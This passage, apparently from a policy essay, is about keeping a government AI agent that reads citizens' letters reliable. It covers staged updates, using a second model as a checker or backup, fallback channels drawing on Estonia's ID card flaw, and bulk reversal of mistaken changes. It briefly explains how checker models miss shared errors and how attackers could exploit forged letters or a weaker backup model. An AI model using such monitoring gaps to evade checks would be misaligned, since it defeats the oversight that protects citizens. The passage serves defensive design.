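Fast repair also depends on people who understand the system. The University of Tartu quotes Paršovs, a researcher who has examined incidents with Estonian cards, as saying that only a handful of people fully understand the card and the systems around it. He said they were busy keeping everything running, and that the same or very similar incidents had happened more than once because nobody had investigated them well enough. Concentrating experts in one team helps only if the team is big enough to improve the system as well as handle emergencies.

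### Updates in stages

A central team that can repair every case in minutes can also damage them all just as quickly. The usual protection is to release an update to a small group of users first. Suppose the agent reads a million letters a week, and officials let a new version read 1% of them. If the new version misreads one letter in 1,000, it will make about ten mistakes in the first week instead of 1,000. Investigators can compare its results with the old version's and stop the release if it does worse.

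A short trial is unlikely to reveal a rare fault. If the new version misreads one letter in 100,000, there is about a 90% chance that it will make no mistakes on the 10,000 letters in the trial. After the full release, it would make about ten mistakes a week. That number could be manageable, but not if each mistake sent a family's income to the wrong account. The trial can also miss a fault that affects only letters people receive at another time of year, such as annual tax bills.

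Urgent security repairs are harder to release in stages because users remain exposed until they get the update. The team could immediately block the risky action for everyone, then release the proper repair in stages. It would need to keep the old version running in the meantime, so a government that rents its model should have a contract that bars the supplier from withdrawing that version without notice.

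A new benefit rule usually has to apply to everyone from the same date, so officials can't introduce it gradually. But they can first run it on last year's claims and examine every case where the result changes. If a small correction to the income limit would disqualify 50,000 people, officials should find out why before the rule takes effect.

### A second model

A second model can check the agent's work or take over when the first model stops. Its value as a checker depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the first. If each model misses 2% of forged letters and they fail independently, both will miss only 0.04%. If the second model misses half of the forgeries that the first misses, both will miss 1%, which is 25 times as many.

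The measurements of shared errors suggest the true figure could be much closer to 1%. Kim and colleagues also found that a model grading other models overrated those less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. This is a particular problem for a government that uses a strong model to check a cheaper one.

Checking against the tax office's records may add more protection than using another language model, because ordinary software can do the check and the letter's author did not write those records.

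The second model is more useful as a replacement during a breakdown. If the main supplier's data centre burns down, a model that another company runs elsewhere could keep answering citizens, even if the two models misread many of the same letters. Officials would have to test the replacement on real tasks beforehand and send it some work regularly. Otherwise they might discover during the emergency that it could not use half the agencies' tools. They should probably also give it fewer powers, since an attacker might cause the breakdown to push everybody onto the weaker model.

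### Other ways to reach a service

A fallback channel is independent only if it avoids the fault that stopped the main one. Estonia's Mobile-ID was independent because it did not use the faulty chips. A telephone line would not be if its staff had to log in through the same system as the public. Officials may not notice these shared dependencies until they switch off the main channel during a quiet hour and see what else stops.

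Schneier's *Lessons Learned from the Estonian National ID Security Flaw* quotes an analysis that recommends depending less on one digital identity platform, encouraging people to use alternatives, and increasing capacity to update cards both remotely and in person. People have to set up an alternative before they need it, and many will not if the main system nearly always works. A government could ask everyone to register a second login when they open an account, but thieves could also use that login to get into the account, so it would need equally careful protection.

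Staffed offices mattered in Estonia even though the update was available online. Of the first 120,000 updates, 23% took place at police service halls. GovInsider's *Estonia’s digital ID shutdown brings security to the spotlight* reports that police stations and other government offices were packed. The affected cards remained valid as physical identity documents, so people could still prove who they were to an official in person. They could not have done this with a digital identity that existed only inside the agent's app.

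Keeping enough staff to cover a complete failure would be extremely expensive. Suppose one large service normally receives 100,000 requests a day through the agent. If officials needed ten minutes for each, the work would take 16,667 hours a day, or about 2,400 people working seven hours each. Forty services of that size would need about 95,000 people. A government could instead staff only for the 5% of requests that cannot wait, such as those from people with no money for food or medicine. It would then need about 4,800 people across all forty services.

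Those officials would need paper forms, a way to make emergency payments and a recent copy of the most important records that they could read without the agent. The benefits agency could also keep paying people on the last version of its list that it knows is correct. None of this would help Joan if she lost her job on the day of the breakdown, because she would not be on that list. She would need an office that could accept a handwritten claim and count it from that day.

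### Undoing actions in bulk

When an agent has made the same mistake in thousands of cases, officials need to correct those cases together. Suppose a faulty update on a Friday night changes the bank account details on record for 5,000 people. At ten minutes a case, clerks would have more than 800 hours of corrections to make on Monday, and some benefits might go out on Tuesday before the clerks finish.

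Software could do most of this if the agency had prepared for it. Every change the agent makes would need a record of the old and new values, the time, the agent's version and the document that led to the change. Officials could then block further account changes, find all 5,000 cases and restore the old details. After an attack, they could also search the records for every change that followed from one forged letter.

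Restoring an old copy of the whole database would be simpler, but if 200 of the 5,000 people had given the agency a new, correct account since the mistake, it would erase those accounts too. The software should restore a value only if nobody has changed it since the mistake, and send the other cases to an official. It should also notify each person through a separate channel, because some may have made other decisions based on the wrong information.

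A seven-day delay on new bank accounts would help here too, because officials could find the fault before any payment went to the wrong place. An agency cannot take back an address once the agent has disclosed it, but it could limit how many addresses the agent can reveal in an hour, so that somebody can stop the fault before it exposes everyone.

Blycha and colleagues argue that a responsible official could not authorise an agent that might exceed its instructions without ways to limit and revoke its authority. For a universal agent, each agency would need its own way to cut off access, because a central switch might fail along with everything else. Anyone who controlled the tool for mass reversal could change thousands of records while appearing to repair them, so the agency should keep the tool outside the agent's reach and require two officials to approve its use.
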